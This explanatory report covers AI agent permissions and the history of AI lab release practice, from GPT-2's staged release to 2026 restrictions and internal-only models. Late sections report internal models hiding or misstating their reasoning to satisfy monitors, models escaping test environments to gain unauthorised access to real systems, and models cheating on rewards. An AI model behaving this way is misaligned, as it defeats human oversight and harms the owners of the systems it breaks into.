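When an agent acts under its user's name, a log that reads "Maria deleted the folder" doesn't show whether Maria or the agent did it. Her employer also can't block the agent without blocking her. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems. Administrators can see what the agent did, give it less access than its user has, and close its account when the job is over. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, industry guidance now recommends a dedicated identity for each agent.

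The extra work falls mainly on administrators. A company with 5,000 employees who each use three agents would have 15,000 more accounts to create, review and eventually delete. Neglected accounts could then accumulate, as old sharing links did.

Reliable figures on how many companies use separate identities are hard to find, but Wu and colleagues' survey covers simpler measures. In August and September 2026, 63 percent of the developers said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53 percent said they restricted what their agents could access, and only 20 percent said they logged or audited what agents did. Approval was still the most common of these measures, although it depends most on people's attention.

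### Would companies choose inherited permissions again?

Companies designing an assistant that only reads and answers would probably still have it inherit its user's permissions today. An assistant that could read more than its user would leak secrets to her, and one that could read much less would be of little help. Microsoft's guidance still relies on the user's existing access, and a new competitor would very likely set the same upper limit.

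Past decisions affect Copilot through a company's existing file permissions. Suppose two companies buy Copilot on the same day. One opened this year and shares files only with named people, while the other has ten years of folders open to everyone. The product and its access rule are the same at both, but only the second company has a salary spreadsheet that Copilot could draw on when any employee asks about pay. This is second-degree path dependence, because an employee who shared a folder too widely in 2016 could not have known that software would one day read all of it.

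Giving an agent all of the user's permissions is harder to defend when the agent can act. Codex and Cursor show that a company can turn isolation on from the start and still attract users. But OpenCode, also a recent product, has no sandbox, so convenience as well as history must be part of the reason agents inherit the user's permissions.

Anthropic changed the approval prompts about 18 months after Claude Code came out, but the new reviewer only checks what the agent does. The agent still runs with the user's full privileges unless the user also turns on a sandbox. No single company can change this alone, because the permissions come from many separate systems, such as code hosts, cloud services and databases. Their owners designed most of these systems to give access to people or to programs that do the same job every day, and would have to change each one to give an agent less access.

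## Release practice at AI labs: from open previews to restricted access

A company has to decide who can use a model before it decides what an agent running on that model may do on someone's computer. OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019, approved customers for GPT-3 case by case, and then put ChatGPT on an open website. Google, which had been much more cautious, followed within months. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to some of their strongest models, and some of their employees wanted to stop releasing such models to the public.

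### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it would not release the model because people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI instead published a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the training data and code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

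Academics reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Critics said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get press coverage. GPT-2 was weak by later standards. OpenAI said it took a few tries to get a good passage, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

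In May OpenAI turned the delay into a procedure called staged release. It published successively larger versions that month, in August and in November, and studied the effects of each before deciding on the next, while outside partners tested the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) describes the purpose as leaving time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

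OpenAI's partners reported mixed results on GPT-2. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the full model was barely more convincing than the largest version already public. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which was not accurate enough to rely on. If such a detector also flagged 5 percent of human writing, then in a set of 100 machine-written and 9,900 human-written articles, it would catch 95 of the former and wrongly flag 495 of the latter. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

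Staged release works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some had taken a similar approach, including the AI company Hugging Face, which held back its own large model. A leak can also end a staged release early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service in 2022, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

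### GPT-3 and case-by-case approval

A company cannot take back published weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. In June 2020, OpenAI began offering customers access to GPT-3 through an API, keeping the model on its own servers. OpenAI (2020) said it chose this approach because selling access would help pay for research, few other organisations could afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused the model.

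OpenAI first offered access to its API as a private beta. Before a developer could release an application to the public, OpenAI reviewed how risky it was, who would use it and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered applications especially prone to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. ChatGPT, released two and a half years after the beta began, let people do this.

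OpenAI relaxed these controls as it gained experience. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list, crediting progress with safeguards (OpenAI 2021). *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI 2022), published the following March, reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected people to generate long fake articles. It later stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, many of them for other purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. A trial showed that the length limit made little difference to rule-breaking. OpenAI learned this from customers, and would have had trouble learning it from laboratory tests, which covered the misuse its staff had thought of.

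OpenAI described the open preview of ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, as the latest step in the same process. It had trained the model to give fewer harmful and untruthful answers, and it hoped the public would find problems it had missed. But according to an account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise that the launch had happened.

### The argument for iterative deployment

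OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing successive models early and learning from their use. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), it argued that society should adjust to powerful AI gradually, while the stakes are still low, so that people can try the systems, governments can write rules, and the company can correct its mistakes. It saw the alternative as building something very powerful in private and having only one chance to get it right.

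OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, attributes the company's "outsized caution" with GPT-2 to its earlier view that AI would become powerful in one sudden leap. On that view, experience with weak systems would be of little use, and a company could only practise being careful. OpenAI now expects steady progress, in which each model is the best available preparation for the next.

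Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2's release (Fortune (2025)). He argued that releasing the model in stages was already iterative deployment, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's posts from 2019 support him, since the company published each version, watched how people used it and then decided about the next. On his reading, iterative deployment can include delays, so a company can learn from use without releasing quickly.

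The argument also depends on how much damage a model can do before anyone corrects it. Suppose that watching the public use a chatbot teaches a company enough to prevent 10 units of harm from its next model:

| Release | Harm prevented later | Harm from undiscovered faults | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, open to everyone | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Strong model, open to everyone | 10 | 50 | −40 |
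| Strong model, 50 selected partners | 6 | 3 | +3 |

These invented figures leave out what users gain from the model itself. They show that open release can be right for a weak model and wrong for a strong one, even if the company learns just as much from both. OpenAI allowed for this in 2023, when it said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. In 2025 it mentioned limiting some future models to trusted users.

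### Google holds back, then hurries

Google had a capable chatbot years before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer there, began it as a side project called Meena, and Noam Shazeer later joined him and helped rename it LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes their attempts to release it. Around 2020 the team proposed a limited release like GPT-2's. Executives refused, saying the chatbot did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. The two also looked for ways to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, and Google ran experiments but gave no public demonstration. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI.

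Earlier controversies had given Google reason for caution. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. Google then faced a staff revolt over military work, a public dispute with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru over a paper on the risks of language models, and an engineer's claim that LaMDA was sentient. It also had more to lose than a start-up, because search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. That year it let the public try LaMDA only through AI Test Kitchen, an app with a sign-up list and a few narrow demonstrations, such as one where users named a place to explore in their imagination (Google (2022)).

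In December 2022, when ChatGPT was already popular, Google's research chief Jeff Dean told staff that the company had more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and would move more conservatively (Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*). Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and released it in March. The New York Times had meanwhile reported that Google was creating a fast-track safety review called the "Green Lane" and would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted. Sam Altman replied publicly that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

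Google employees who tested Bard warned against releasing it. One called it "a pathological liar", and another said its advice on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, reportedly overruled her team's risk evaluation shortly before the launch (PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*).

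Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since defended the earlier delay. He said in 2025 that the chatbot still had many problems and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway (NDTV). In April 2026 he again said that Google had chosen to wait because systems like LaMDA were not reliable enough (The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026)). The warnings about Bard make his claim about reliability plausible, but they also suggest that Google released a chatbot before solving the problem.

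Google could drop its caution in a few months because nobody outside the company had built anything that depended on Google not offering a chatbot.

### How early release became a habit

People soon come to depend on an open release. ChatGPT and the API brought in subscribers and business customers, whose payments help fund OpenAI's research, so every month of delay leaves less money to develop the next model. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and investors wanted fast growth, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

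Rivals' release schedules add pressure, since a company that waits may lose customers without making the world any safer. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused the department's terms on safety grounds. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said AI companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

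Staff at a company come to organise their work around launch dates, much as Alexa's staff organised themselves around separate kinds of request. Sales and product teams prepare for a date, and safety testers have to finish before it. OpenAI spent nine months on the staged release of GPT-2 and two weeks preparing ChatGPT. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. A short test can find wrong answers but is unlikely to find an effect like users' growing attachment to GPT-4o.

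Users come to expect each new model to arrive soon and with few limits. After customers complained about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, Anthropic revised its newest models within months.

A lab founded today would need revenue and face the same rivals, so it would probably release early too. Present incentives explain most of the practice of early release. The past matters more for details, such as how many weeks testers get and who has the authority to delay a launch.

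### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The model was much better than earlier ones at breaking into computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software first. The Blaze listed Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and compared the decision to OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

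The evidence of danger was stronger for Mythos than for GPT-2, when OpenAI was mostly guessing about future misuse. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public data in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic made a model of this class generally available as Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests to a weaker model. By November the company had settled on two levels of access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A hospital's security team might therefore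 get help from Mythos with an attack on its own network that Fable would refuse to give a stranger. This is close to how OpenAI handled GPT-3 in 2020.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic said that month that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It said it would still release the model broadly soon, but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

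### A reversal, or exceptions to the old rule

The restrictions show that labs can still hold a model back. They could do so easily because nobody had yet built a product or a habit around Mythos Preview, so withholding it disrupted no existing use. Both companies also keep their weights on their own servers, which lets them offer the same model to different people on different terms. OpenAI preserved that option in 2020 when it sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model.

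General release is still the default. Anthropic released a public model of the same class two months after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI promised a broad release about three weeks after announcing a slowdown. Both companies restricted public use of their models in a few dangerous fields and left other uses open. These restrictions look like exceptions to the old practice. It would be better evidence of a reversal if a lab withheld a model for a year or more even though its customers wanted it and a rival was selling something similar.

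David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, doubted that the company had changed enough. He had resigned by early October and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The delay to Astra supports the second claim. Robinson's complaint is one person's judgement, but his job gave him a close view of how the company prepared the safety case for each release.

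### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep building frontier models but use them only inside the company.

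OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that it might slow down or hold back even if that required sacrifices. It said it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

The first argument for keeping a model inside the company is that it limits misuse. Criminals outside the company have no access to the model, and the company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. Outsiders could still benefit from what the model produces. For example, if a mathematician at the company used it to prove a theorem, anyone could read the published proof without having access to the model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might one day release technologies developed by an AI instead of the AI itself.

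Public use may also no longer teach companies what they need to know. Iterative deployment depends on someone noticing the failures. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A user who gets a convincing answer from such a model has no reason to report a failure.

The events of summer 2026 are the strongest support for Anthropic's position. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations (Fortune (2026)). One target was Hugging Face. The companies were still testing these models internally, so a ban on public release would not have prevented the attacks.

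An unreleased model can also do a great deal of work inside a lab. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release, so it is not an example of a product withheld for safety. But a hidden fault in such a model could spread, because the code and data it produces may go into its successors. Companies may also take less care with a model they don't expect to sell. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less strictly than it might have, because it initially saw GPT-3 as an internal research project.

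Internal-only use would also leave the most powerful AI with a few companies, and outside researchers and governments would know less about what it can do. OpenAI argued in 2023 that wide access helps to decentralise power. That argument suits its business, but it is still a serious objection to internal-only use. Giving government evaluators and independent researchers access to internal models would partly address this objection without a public launch.

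### The proposal for capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), the limits would rise over time, and a lab could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Unlike a rule about public access, a limit on capability could apply to models that a company never releases. It would also reduce the fear that a careful lab will lose to a faster one, provided the other labs keep to the agreement.

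The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it reported a perplexity of 8.6 on one reading test. The previous record was 99, and OpenAI put human performance at about 1 to 2.

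Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. He also expected such a limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Mills links this kind of training to models cheating to earn their rewards.
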